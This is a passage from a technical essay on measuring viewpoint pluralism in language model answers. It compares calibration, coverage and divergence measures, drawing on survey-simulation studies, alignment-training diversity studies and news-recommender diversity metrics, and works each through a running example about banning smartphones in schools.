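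They then trained a regression on some of the questions to convert the model's shares into human ones. They call this calibration, but it corrects the shares afterwards, whereas Steck's calibration compares them with a target. The correction raised alignment by 16.3% on average, and one to ten examples were often enough. After it, all the methods averaged about 85% alignment.

The correction may achieve this partly by discarding the model's answers. On the World Values Survey, with no group named, nine of the 15 corrected scores published for different models and methods are exactly 80.3%. In those cases, the regression had most likely learned to predict the same flat distribution whatever the model's output. Kambhatla and colleagues warn that their method, which corrects each option separately, risks smoothing the shares too much. It also improved alignment for some groups but reduced it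 for others. For stated percentages, average alignment rose from 74.1% to 84.9% for Central America and Mexico, but fell from 86.2% to 84.1% for Northern Europe.

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that no option had more than 60% support in 56.8% of the combinations of question and country in GlobalOpinionQA, so a model that simply gives the majority answer will often be wrong. Its method has a model consider the question from perspectives related to age, gender and religion, predicts a distribution for each, and averages the distributions. In one example, this reduced the JS divergence from 0.169 to 0.019. The paper also reports a separate divergence for the less popular answers, which addresses the problem of missing minority views more directly.

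### Flattening and caricature

A model can match each country fairly well and still misrepresent how countries differ. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) call it flattening when a model makes countries too similar and caricature when it makes them too different. To measure this, they average the answer shares across countries and calculate the JS divergence between each country's shares and that average. They do this for real and simulated answers, then divide the simulated result by the real one. A result of 100% means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones do.

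They had four models simulate 300 people per country, using questions from the World Values Survey and a personality test. The prompts described these people in three ways. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the World Values Survey:

| What the prompt said about each person | JS divergence from the country's real answers | Differences between countries, compared with real ones |
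|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.247 | 439% |
| A one-line persona expanded into a profile | 0.123 | 61% |
| A detailed list of traits and beliefs | 0.085 | 27% |

The third method usually came closest to each country's real answers, but it removed almost three-quarters of the divergence between countries. It removed the most in all eight combinations of model and survey, perhaps partly because it drew people's traits from the same list for every country.

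A second experiment shows why the usual measure doesn't detect this. Chae and colleagues replaced each country's shares in the real survey answers with the average across countries. This removed every national difference, but on the World Values Survey the resulting JS divergence was only 9.3% of the median for the models' simulations. The models' other errors were so large that complete flattening would hardly have affected their scores.

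The new measure reflects how much countries differ but not in which direction, so a model that swapped two countries' opinions could still score 100%. It also needs to accompany the ordinary divergence, because a model could get the size of the differences right while getting every country's answers wrong.

### From multiple choice to free text

A survey test asks a model to choose between A, B, C and D, which people rarely ask a chatbot to do. Model 1 would have to pick one letter, although its normal answers set out four views. If it picked letters in the same proportions as Model 2, the two would get the same score, and their scores wouldn't show the most important difference between them.

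Fixed options also limit the views that can appear. Someone who wants to ban phones only during exams has to choose the nearest option, and the model is limited to the same options. Free-text answers could express such views, but there would be no published shares to compare with the model's answers. The tester would need to ask a sample of people the same open question, then sort their answers and the model's into views.

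Sorting answers by view introduces errors that a larger sample doesn't remove. If a judge assigns 10% of answers to the wrong view, spread evenly over the other four, a perfectly calibrated model would appear to have a total variation distance of about 0.04. With the same judge, a model that never argued for E would appear to do so in 2.5% of its answers, which could hide the omission. Real judges, like the one in PluralEval, may make larger errors that also favour some views.

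Calibration also doesn't measure the reasons behind a view. Wu and Bodhwani note that a model can match how often people give each answer without giving their reasons for it. Half of a ban's supporters might worry about bullying and half about exam results. A model that mentioned only exam results could still match the public's levels of support and opposition perfectly.

### Calibrating preferences between pairs of answers

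*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of matching shares without needing a list of views. Developers often train models with a reward function, which scores answers and is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If 60% of people prefer answer X to answer Y, a single reward function that always ranks X higher represents only the majority.

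Halpern and colleagues use a set of weighted reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score the first answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer answer X to answer Y, functions with a combined weight of 0.6 should score X higher. The error is the average squared difference between that weight and the share of people. A single function that scores X higher has an error of 0.4², or 0.16, on that pair.

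The number of functions needed provably depends on the acceptable error, not on the number of people. Halving the permitted error requires at most about twice as many functions. Finding a perfectly calibrated set can be computationally infeasible, so the practical method adds one function at a time and trains each to reduce the remaining error. On four datasets, one of which used scores from models instead of human ratings, two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible result for any single function that always picks a winner.

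Calibration scores have a noise floor too. In one of the datasets, about four people rated each pair. If the true split is 60–40, the share among four people has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 4, or 0.06, so even a perfectly calibrated set would seem to have that much error. Halpern and colleagues prove that this noise adds the same amount to every set's expected score, so comparisons between sets remain valid.

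Pairwise calibration can support distributional pluralism if developers train a separate model with each reward function and choose between the models at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues caution that this may be wrong for highly contested issues, where a neutral answer is often safer. People's preferences between answers can also differ from their views on the question. A supporter of the whole-day ban might prefer a fair summary of all the positions to a poor argument for the ban.

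Even perfect pairwise calibration doesn't determine how many people would put each answer first. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits 50–50, and Y is nobody's first choice. In a second population, all six rankings are equally common. Every pair again splits 50–50, but Y is the first choice of a third of the people. The same set of reward functions would be perfectly calibrated for both populations.

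## Can a model cover every view and still misstate how common each one is?

An answer can mention every view on a question and still mislead readers about how many people hold each one. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political bias in AI-written news summaries, gives an example in which half of the source articles lean left, a quarter are centrist and a quarter lean right. The summary devotes 80% of its content to the left, 15% to the centre and 5% to the right. All three perspectives appear, so coverage is complete, but the total variation distance between the mix of perspectives in the summary and the mix in the articles is 0.30.

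The reverse is also possible. Over ten answers, Model 2 in the smartphone example nearly matches the population's mix of views, but each reader sees only one.

### Which model comes out ahead?

The table gives the two models' scores for coverage and for total variation distance from the population, counting each view once per answer:

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage per answer | 0.8 | 0.2 |
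| Distance from the population, ten answers pooled | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Distance from the population, average of single answers | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Model 2 is better calibrated than Model 1 when the tester pools the answers, but much worse when the tester scores each one separately. An answer that argues for a single view has a distance of 1 minus the share of people who hold that view, which is 0.60 for the whole-day ban and 0.90 for a ban for younger pupils only. Model 2's average distance of 0.71 is therefore 1 minus its weighted coverage per answer, 0.29.

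Pooled answers suit survey simulations. But Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that when a user asks a question only once, sampling views in proportion to how common they are hides the plurality it is supposed to represent. In a survey they use, 80% of American adults said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat and 10% were unsure. A model that matched these shares would give one user in ten a confident answer that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend add that even if every opinion is legitimate, each user still sees only one.

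Coverage and calibration can also conflict within a single answer. Suppose a model starts with the most popular view on smartphones and adds the others in order of popularity, mentioning each once:

| Views in the answer | Coverage | Distance from the population |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| A, B | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 1.0 | 0.30 |

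Up to the third view, each addition improves both coverage and calibration. After that, coverage keeps rising but calibration gets worse, because mentioning all views equally gives a rare view far more than its share. A developer who looked only at the calibration distance would remove D and E from the answer.

### Counting by answer, mention or words

Model 1's distance of 0.25 depends on counting every mention equally. Suppose that in each of its answers, the case for the whole-day ban takes up 70% of the words and the other three views get 10% each. The tester could then count in at least three ways:

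| What the tester counts | Model 1's shares for A, B, C, D and E | Distance from the population |
|---|---|---|
| The main view of each answer | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0% | 0.60 |
| Mentions | 25, 25, 25, 25, 0% | 0.25 |
| Words | 70, 10, 10, 10, 0% | 0.30 |

Model 2 scores 0.05 on all three counts if its answers are equally long. Model 1's distances by mentions and by words are similar, but the whole-day ban, which 40% of people support, gets too little weight by mentions and too much by words. Total variation distance doesn't show the direction of an error, so a tester should report the shares as well.

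Each way of counting makes an assumption about readers. Counting main views assumes they remember only the position an answer argues for most. Counting mentions assumes one sentence about a view affects them as much as five paragraphs. Counting words assumes the effect is proportional to length, so a short, forceful argument would matter less than a long, rambling one.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* has an example where the choice between counting mentions and counting words matters. A summary that the study classifies as unfair uses nine words to describe the Democrats' infrastructure plan, including its cost, and five to say that Republicans also made a proposal. The parties are equal if we count mentions, but the split is 64% to 36% if we count words. Even the word count understates the difference, because readers learn nothing about what the Republicans proposed.

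For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot neutral questions in the languages of five countries before the 2024 European Parliament election, and counted the parties and politicians named in the answers. ChatGPT named the radical right more often than any other political family. The researchers call this measure salience, which fits because a count of mentions doesn't distinguish a warning about a party from a recommendation to vote for it.

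If words are the unit, one answer can do well on both coverage and calibration. Model 1 could give 42% of its words to A, 32% to B, 16% to C and 10% to D. Its distance would fall to 0.05, the same as Model 2's, and its coverage would remain 0.8. But including a rare view in proportion can require a long answer. To give E its 5% share in a single 20-word sentence, the answer would have to be 400 words long. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that longer responses are harder to read, and that adding one group's perspective may reduce another group's approval of the answer.

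A shorter solution is to say how common each view is. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this as a remedy for false balance, and Wagner and Abend prefer it to sampling. An answer could list all five views on smartphones and give the survey figure for each. A tester who counted only mentions would penalize this answer for a distance of 0.30 from the population, even though the shares it states would be exactly right.

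However, a model has to know how common each view is to report it accurately. In a study by Meister and colleagues, GPT-4 stated percentages that would often have misinformed readers, though newer models may do better. Wagner and Abend accept that models often state inaccurate percentages, but they regard this as a gap in the models' knowledge that ordinary training can reduce.

### Judging the same answers by two standards

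Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, had judges score the same answers once for proportion and once for coverage. They work at Amazon on systems that search a collection of documents and have a language model summarize the results. Their 156 questions were about hotels, cars and selling on Amazon. They compared several ways of choosing the documents, including matching the mix of sentiment in the whole collection and spreading the selection as widely as possible along the sentiment scale.

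Five language models then compared each answer with the one produced using ordinary search, which picks the most relevant documents. To judge proportion, the models were given the true distribution of opinion and chose the answer whose emphasis matched it better. To judge coverage, they chose the answer with more distinct viewpoints, including rare ones. The table shows how often each method beat ordinary search when the system used five documents. The remaining comparisons were ties or losses.

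| How the system chose documents | Won on proportion | Won on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the mix of sentiment | 34% | 38% |
| Matching the mix, but also weighing relevance | 23% | 36% |
| Spreading the selection widely | 26% | 35% |

Matching the mix beats spreading the selection by eight percentage points when judged on proportion, but by only three when judged on coverage. The version that also weighs relevance trails spreading on one standard and is very slightly ahead on the other. The judges also agreed more on coverage than on proportion. For one pair, chance-corrected agreement was 0.62 on coverage but 0.39 on proportion, even though they could see the true shares when judging proportion.

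The same conflict appeared in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024). One of its measures compares the percentage of distinct positive opinions that a summary mentions with the percentage of distinct negative ones. The other checks whether the summary reflects the proportions in the source texts. On the same datasets, the two measures gave very different results about which models were fair.

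### A test on book reviews

In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) measured coverage and calibration on free text. They chose 100 popular books from the website Goodreads and took 1,500 human reviews of each, using 1,000 to build the categories and keeping 500 for comparison. The method has two levels:

1. Split the reviews into sentences, convert each sentence to an embedding, and group similar sentences. Each group represents one aspect of the book that people write about. The algorithm decides how many groups there are and leaves out sentences that don't fit any.
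2. Describe each review by the groups its sentences belong to, then sort whole reviews into five clusters. Each cluster represents a perspective, meaning a typical combination of aspects.

Five models then wrote reviews of the same books. The researchers tried a plain prompt, a higher temperature, and persona prompts, which told the model to write as a particular invented person. At both levels they calculated the share of human groups that appeared at least once in a model's reviews, which they treat as a test of Overton pluralism. They also calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human shares, as a test of distributional pluralism. With persona prompts, the results were:

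| Writer | Sentence groups covered | Divergence from people, sentence groups | Review clusters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 0.12 | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 0.17 | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 75.6% | 0.23 | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.1% | 0.24 | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.5% | 0.26 | 50.4% |
| People (held-out reviews) | – | – | 97.6% |

Gemini 2.5 wrote at least one sentence about nearly everything people write about, but its reviews fell into fewer than two of the five clusters on average. The models' ranking at the review level is the exact reverse of their ranking at the sentence level, so the choice of unit determines which model looks most pluralistic. The reversal is not exact with the other prompts, where OLMo 2 1B ranked first at both levels. The review-level scores also varied a lot from book to book.

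Even at the sentence level, where Gemini covered nearly every aspect, it didn't write about each one as often as people do. The published entropies convert to effective numbers of about 32 equally common groups per book for people and 22 for Gemini with personas. Majer and colleagues conclude that rarer aspects remain underrepresented. A similar gap exists within single summaries. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarized 1,000 people's opinions at a time, and every model was worse at representing people who considered their own view a minority opinion than at representing the rest.

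The size of Gemini's divergence, 0.12, is harder to interpret. The table of review-level results labels the divergence as squared, which suggests that the sentence-level figures are square roots. If so, the divergence is only about 0.014.

### Are the groups viewpoints?

To check the sentence groups, Majer and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 four sentences from one group and an intruder from another, and asked it to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 94.6% of the time when the four sentences were typical of their group and the intruder came from another group picked at random, and 72.4% of the time when the four sentences were chosen at random and the intruder came from the most similar group. The groups are therefore fairly distinct.

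A distinct group isn't necessarily a viewpoint, however. One of the errors involved a group about books that everyone should read. Most of its sentences recommended the book, but one reviewer wrote that it was on many such lists and they were "not really sure why". GPT-4.1 picked this sentence as the intruder, although the algorithm had placed it in the group. The sentences expressed opposite opinions on the same topic, so a model that only praised the book would still cover the group, and the critics' view would not count as missing.

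Splitting each group into positive and negative sentences before calculating coverage would probably lower the models' scores, perhaps considerably, because models write more favourable reviews than people do. On a scale from −1 to 1, human reviews had an average sentiment of 0.03. GPT-4.1 mini's reviews averaged 0.92 with the plain prompt and 0.66 with personas, and even Gemini's averaged 0.26 with personas.

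The review clusters raise a different problem. Suppose we sorted the smartphone answers by their combination of views, as the method does with reviews. Model 1's answers would all go into one cluster, because they contain the same four views, and Model 2's would go into four. If people's answers formed five clusters, coverage would be 0.2 for Model 1 and 0.8 for Model 2, the reverse of their coverage per answer. A low score at this level may mean that a model's reviews are narrow, or that every one of them is broad in the same way. Majer and colleagues favour the first reading and call the models' variety of aspects "merely performative", but the score alone is consistent with both.

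Review length may also affect the results. The formal definition of a perspective uses the share of a review's sentences in each group, but the description of the implementation mentions counts. With counts, a two-sentence review and a two-page review could fall into different clusters even if their balance of content were the same. People's reviews may well vary more in length than a model's.

### Does pooling test Overton pluralism?

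Majer and colleagues count a group as covered if it appears anywhere in a model's reviews of a book. The definition in Sorensen and colleagues gives this some support, since a set of responses can be Overton-pluralistic if it contains every reasonable answer, as can a single response that synthesizes the whole set. But a person who asks for a review receives only one, and coverage pooled across reviews doesn't distinguish Model 1 from Model 2.

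*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* also pools a model's texts, but presents its coverage score as a measure of distributional pluralism. That label doesn't fit the book-review measure well either, because a single sentence is enough to cover a group, however often people mention it. Pooled coverage tests whether a model ever expresses a view, which is necessary but not sufficient for distributional pluralism.

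Writing a book review is a poor test of Overton pluralism because a review normally gives one reader's opinion, and persona prompts ask for a particular person's. A model that presented every possible reaction to a novel would be ignoring the request.

### Does alignment training move variety into single answers?

If a model changes from Model 2's style to Model 1's, its answers become more alike, but each one covers more views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argued that alignment training has this effect, and that earlier reports of lost diversity had missed the wider coverage within each answer.

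The study compared the base version of Llama 2, which had only learned to predict text, with the chat version, which Meta had trained to be a helpful assistant. Both had 7 billion parameters. The models answered 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is. Each model answered every question five times.

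As expected, the chat model's answers resembled each other more. On the yes-or-no questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36. The average answer also grew from 37 words to 412, leaving far more room for several views.

Lake and colleagues then looked for useful content that the chat model had lost. GPT-4 rated each base model answer for helpfulness and for how much of its content also appeared in the chat model's answer. The base answers with the most missing content tended to be unhelpful. For example, training removed a block of computer code that the base model had given in place of an answer.

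GPT-4 labelled each answer to the yes-or-no questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both. The chat model was also more consistent from one answer to the next. Lake and colleagues concluded that distributional pluralism had fallen and Overton pluralism had risen. Showing the base model a few examples of good answers in the prompt moved it in the same direction, so retraining wasn't essential.

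The main objection is that yes-or-no questions are too simple to show whether a model covers every view but misstates how common each one is. An answer that discussed only two of the five views on smartphones, a whole-day ban and no restrictions at all, would count as "both" despite leaving out the other three. An answer with nine paragraphs on one side and a sentence on the other would also count as "both". For questions like the one about Noah's Ark, presenting both sides may be false balance, and the labels include no check on whether each side is valid.

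The comparison also lacks human data. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect views that the base model never expresses. Without human data, their results also don't show that the base model had much distributional pluralism to lose. Its answers varied, but nobody checked whether their proportions matched those of people's opinions.

### What later studies found

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) confirmed the fall in variety between answers in a newer model family, Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. The average embedding distance between answers fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the version trained to reason step by step and 0.11 for the version trained to answer directly. On questions from PRISM, the collection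 that supplied most of OvertonBench's questions, the reasoning version lost 78% of its variety.

They also tested whether the loss of variety came only from removing bad answers, as Lake and colleagues had largely argued. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured variety again among only the correct answers. 83% of the loss remained in an instruction-following test and 38% in a programming test. Removing errors therefore explains only part of the loss, and how much depends on the task. This method can't separate good answers from bad ones on contested questions, because those have no answer key.

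These results are consistent with a shift towards Overton pluralism. Karouzos and colleagues didn't measure how many views each answer contained, and a model that had completely adopted Model 1's style would show the same fall in variety. A natural language inference model also still detected contradictions among the reasoning model's answers to PRISM questions, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these were different stances or just inconsistency.

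Stories are a clearer case, because a story usually has one main character and one setting, so putting more into each story can't make up for less variety between stories. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) used a language model to label features such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. It found that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, produced much less varied stories than their base models.

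Evidence about single answers to contested questions is mixed. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that models tended to give balanced responses on abortion and LGBT rights rather than a direct yes or no. On opinion questions more generally, they often gave arguments that supported their answer and left out opposing views. The shift that Lake and colleagues observed may therefore be strongest on topics where developers have trained models to be careful.

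All eight models tested on OvertonBench had been through alignment training, yet their average coverage was low, which suggests that the shift is far from complete. The benchmark included no base models, so it can't show how much of the models' coverage came from that training.

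## What do measures built for news recommendation add?

Variety in news recommendations is supposed to serve democracy as well as prevent boredom, which is its main purpose in film recommendations. But people disagree about what democracy requires of citizens. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) therefore bases its measures on four theories of democracy and works out what a good selection of news would look like under each. A selection can score well under one theory and badly under another, and the same is true of the views in a language model's answers.

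### Four theories of democracy

The four theories come from a 2019 paper by Natali Helberger, a scholar of information law. In liberal theory, individual freedom comes first, and citizens know best what they need. A liberal recommender helps people pursue their own interests in a style that suits them. It shows them news about prominent issues, especially around elections, but otherwise recommending only cat videos and celebrity news is acceptable if that is what they choose.

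Citizens have more responsibility in participatory theory, where they play an active role in their community and can't ignore politics. They should all read about the same topics, though not necessarily in the same articles, and the opinions they come across should reflect those in society. In deliberative theory, people form their opinions by comparing them with opposing ones, so competing views should get equal space and be presented in a calm, rational tone. Critical theorists object that this emphasis on reason and agreement hides conflict and inequality. They want recommenders to draw attention to marginalized people, including those who express themselves angrily.

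If a head teacher asks a chatbot about banning smartphones, a good answer could look different under each theory. A liberal answer would focus on what she wanted to know, such as how to run a lessons-only ban. A participatory answer would give the most popular views the most space, and a deliberative one would treat all five views equally. A critical answer might begin with pupils who tend to be overlooked in the debate, such as those who use a phone to monitor their diabetes.

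Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't rank the theories. They leave the choice to each media organization.

### Five measures

The paper derives five measures from these theories. The right-hand column of the table suggests an equivalent for language models.

| Measure | What it compares in news | Equivalent for model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Recommended articles and the user's reading history | An answer and the user's own views or reading level |
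| Fragmentation | The news stories shown to different users | The views given to different users who ask the same question |
| Activation | The strength of emotion in recommended and available articles | The emotional tone of an answer |
| Representation | The mix of opinions and a target mix | The mix of viewpoints and a reference distribution |
| Alternative Voices | Mentions of people from minority and majority groups | Whom the answer cites |

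Calibration here covers difficulty as well as topic. Someone who knows a lot about politics and little about medicine may want harder articles on politics than on medicine. Separating difficulty from topic is useful for chatbots, because a model can explain a smartphone ban to a twelve-year-old in simpler words without changing which views it presents.

The desired scores differ between theories. A dash means that the paper's summary table sets no target.

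| Theory | Calibration (topic) | Calibration (difficulty) | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative Voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Close match | Close match | High | – | – | – |
| Participatory | Loose match | Close match | Low | Medium | Reflective | Medium |
| Deliberative | – | – | Low | Low | Equal | – |
| Critical | – | – | – | High | Inverse | High |

The equivalents for model answers are extrapolated from research on news. The doctoral thesis *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (Vrijenhoek, 2026) gives examples of studies by other groups that build on the measures. These studies deal with online conversations, a news app, optimizing recommenders, readers' democratic participation and the framing of news, but not with chatbot answers.

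### Three targets for the mix of views

Representation is the closest of the five to the tests of pluralism that researchers already run on language models. Vrijenhoek and colleagues calculate it with KL divergence and keep the formula the same for every theory, changing only the target:

- A reflective target, for participatory theory, uses the shares of opinions in the pool of available articles, as a stand-in for society.
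- An equal target, for deliberative theory, gives every opinion the same share.
- An inverse target, for critical theory, gives the largest shares to the least common opinions.

A score of zero always means a perfect match, but which model scores better can depend on the target. The table shows the total variation distance between each of the two smartphone models and each target, with all ten answers pooled and every mention of a view counted equally.

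| Target | Target shares for A, B, C, D and E | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Equal | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Inverse | 6, 8, 16, 24, 47% | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Model 2 does much better against the reflective target and worse against the other two, even though the answers are the same. A claim that one model is "more representative" therefore means little unless the tester states the target. The reflective target matches the media scholars' ideal of reflection, which resembles distributional pluralism, and the equal target matches their ideal of openness, which resembles a stricter form of Overton pluralism.

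Equal and inverse targets also depend heavily on the list of viewpoints. If the tester leaves out E (no restrictions) because only 5% of people support it, the equal target for each remaining view becomes 25%, and Model 1's distance from that target falls from 0.20 to zero. If the tester instead splits the whole-day ban into two views, one in which pupils hand in their phones and one in which they keep them in their bags, the equal target gives the ban a third of the space instead of a fifth. A reflective target would still give the two versions 40% between them.

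Another problem with the inverse target is that Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't give a formula for inverting the population shares. In the table, each target share is proportional to 1 divided by the population share. Under this rule, if we added a view held by one person in a thousand, its target would be about 96% of the space. A milder rule subtracts each population share from 1 and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This gives E a target of 24% instead of 47%, and the distances fall to 0.24 for Model 1 and 0.38 for Model 2.

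### A high divergence has no direction

*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim of critical theory differently, as a high divergence from the pool of available articles. This is riskier than aiming for a low divergence from an inverse target, because even a model that promotes the most popular view can have a high divergence. A model that always argued for the whole-day ban, the most popular view, would be 0.60 from the population, and one that always argued for no restrictions, the least popular view, would be 0.95 from it. The inverse target in the table separates the two models more clearly, with distances of 0.94 and 0.53.

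A study of news framing shows how this can mislead. In *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025) labelled articles with 15 "frames", or angles on a story, such as economics or morality. They then adjusted a recommender to favour either frames a user had read before or unfamiliar ones, and measured how far the mix of recommended frames diverged from the mix in the whole dataset.

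With Brazilian news, favouring unfamiliar frames raised the divergence from 0.45 to 0.50. With Danish news, the divergence was highest, at 0.74, for the most personalized recommendations, which most strongly favoured familiar frames. Yet the study's summary of its measures describes a high score as "diverse frames". Dattawad and colleagues caution that whether a high or low divergence is desirable depends on the goal, and that an equal target might suit some purposes better than the dataset's own mix.

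### What practitioners mean by diversity

Media organizations may not have a single target. In the interviews at a Dutch broadcaster, a news organization and a library, Vrijenhoek and colleagues gave each of the twelve participants 15 items based on their organization's catalogue and asked them to pick a diverse selection of five while thinking aloud. Most tried to make the items differ from one another, particularly in category. Some looked for diversity within an item, such as a political programme with guests from most of the major parties. The first approach resembles Model 2 and the second resembles Model 1. One person at the broadcaster suggested combining them by choosing items on different topics that each contained several perspectives.

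The participants also disagreed about how the selection should relate to society. One idea was to represent political parties roughly in proportion to their share of government, which is a reflective target. Others favoured political outsiders, minority cultures or parts of the world that the public knows little about, which is closer to an inverse target. The broadcaster wanted people to recognize themselves in its programmes but also to learn about people unlike them, and these aims can conflict.

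Participants sometimes wanted less variety. The news organization wanted to recommend only articles of a certain quality, and someone at the library wanted books that fit the time a reader had. Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that meaningful diversity can involve holding one aspect constant while varying another. Someone testing a language model could likewise require every answer to be accurate and relevant, and measure variety only among the viewpoints.

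### One formula for all five measures

The original measures were hard to compare because they used different scales. Calibration ran from zero to infinity and Activation from −1 to 1, and only Fragmentation took account of the order of the articles. *RADio*, whose name is short for "rank-aware divergence metrics to measure normative diversity", replaces them with a single formula:

D\*(P, Q) = Σ Q\*(x) × f(P\*(x) ÷ Q\*(x))

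Q is the list of recommendations and P is whatever the tester compares it with, such as the user's history or the pool of available articles. The sum runs over categories x, for example topics or opinions. The function f determines the type of divergence. Vrijenhoek and colleagues prefer this one, which produces the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and report the square root of the result:

f(t) = ½ [(t + 1) log₂(2 ÷ (t + 1)) + t log₂ t]

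The asterisks mark shares that are weighted by rank. Each item has a weight of 1 divided by its rank, so the first counts twice as much as the second and ten times as much as the tenth. A category's share is the total weight of its items divided by the total weight of the list. If P has no meaningful order, as with a pool of articles, its items all count equally.

All scores now run from 0 to 1, but two of the measures lose information. Activation used to be positive if the recommended articles were more emotional than the available ones, and negative if they were calmer. Alternative Voices used to show whether minorities were over- or under-represented. A divergence is never negative, so it gives only the size of these differences.

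RADio\*, an extended version of the framework in a chapter of Vrijenhoek's thesis, reduces the design of a measure to three questions: which feature to measure, which distribution to compare it with, and whether the divergence should be low or high. Small decisions can still change the results considerably. For example, comparing recommendations with users' histories by detailed subcategory instead of broad category raised the average divergence from about 0.6 to about 0.8, even though the recommendations were the same. Dividing viewpoints more finely would probably have a similar effect.

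### Why did random lists diverge most?

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the formula on MIND, a public dataset of articles from Microsoft's MSN News and clicks by a million users over six weeks in 2019. They compared two simple methods, choosing the most popular articles and choosing at random, with four recommenders trained to predict clicks.

| Measure | Four trained recommenders | Most popular | Random |
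|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Calibration (difficulty) | 0.35–0.36 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Fragmentation | 0.88–0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Activation | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Representation | 0.12–0.14 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Alternative Voices | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The test shows that the formula works on real data, but it provides little evidence about viewpoints. MIND has no opinion labels, so the test measured Representation using mentions of politicians and parties instead. For Alternative Voices, it counted anyone without a Wikipedia page as a minority voice, which Vrijenhoek and colleagues call a large oversimplification.

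The random lists diverged most on every measure. This is unsurprising for Calibration and Fragmentation, because random choices ignore a user's history and seldom give two users the same stories. The other three results are harder to explain, because those measures compare each list with the pool of candidate articles, and random selections from a pool should, on average, have the same mix as the pool. Neither *RADio* nor the thesis explains why the random lists diverged so much on these three measures.

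Chance accounts for part of the random lists' Representation score. The researchers scored each list separately and then averaged the scores, so errors in opposite directions did not cancel out. Each score was based on the top ten articles, weighted by 1/rank, which makes their mix about as noisy as that of five or six equally weighted articles. But chance affects the other recommenders too, so if they chose articles without regard to which politicians appeared in them, their Representation scores should be about the same as the random lists' score, not half as high.

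The thesis repeats the test with KL divergence on a sample of 35,000 users, where the random lists score 1.12 on Representation and the other lists score between 0.10 and 0.12. KL divergence penalizes missing categories heavily, so the random lists may often have lacked politicians or parties that were present in the pool. According to a footnote, the random selection took place later in the processing than the rest, which may also have contributed to the high score. Vrijenhoek reports a later test of topic calibration using *RADio-*, a simplified version of the code. In that test the random lists no longer diverged most, scoring 0.662 compared with 0.665 for the most popular articles.

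The effect of averaging matters for language models because Model 2 resembles a random recommender. Each of its answers gives one view, drawn from nearly the same mix as the population's, so its pooled answers are much closer to the population than its single answers are. *Recommenders with a mission* says that recommendations have to be complete and unbiased only in aggregate, yet it averages the scores of individual recommendations, which penalizes each one for being incomplete. A fourth question for testers of language models is therefore whether to pool the answers and score them together or score each answer and average the results.

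Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2024) give a reason for scoring each list separately in *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention*. They cite a study in which recommendation quality affected people's opinion of a system within a session of about 15 minutes, and argue that a dissatisfied user may leave before the recommendations average out. The argument applies even more to someone who asks a chatbot only once.

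### Does the order of the views matter?

The order of Model 1's four views doesn't affect its coverage or its ordinary distance from the population, but it makes a large difference with a rank discount. The table gives distances from the population for two orders. The third column uses RADio's weights, and the fourth uses a gentler discount from search research, 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1).

| Order of views | No discount | 1/rank | Gentler discount |
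|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The first order does well because the weights fall at roughly the same rate as the popularity of the views. With weights of 1/rank, A gets 48% of the total weight, B 24%, C 16% and D 12%, and no other choice or order of four paragraphs with one view each matches the population more closely. In the reverse order, the ban for younger pupils gets 48%, although only 10% of people support it. RADio's preferred measure, the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0.18 for the first order and 0.45 for the second.

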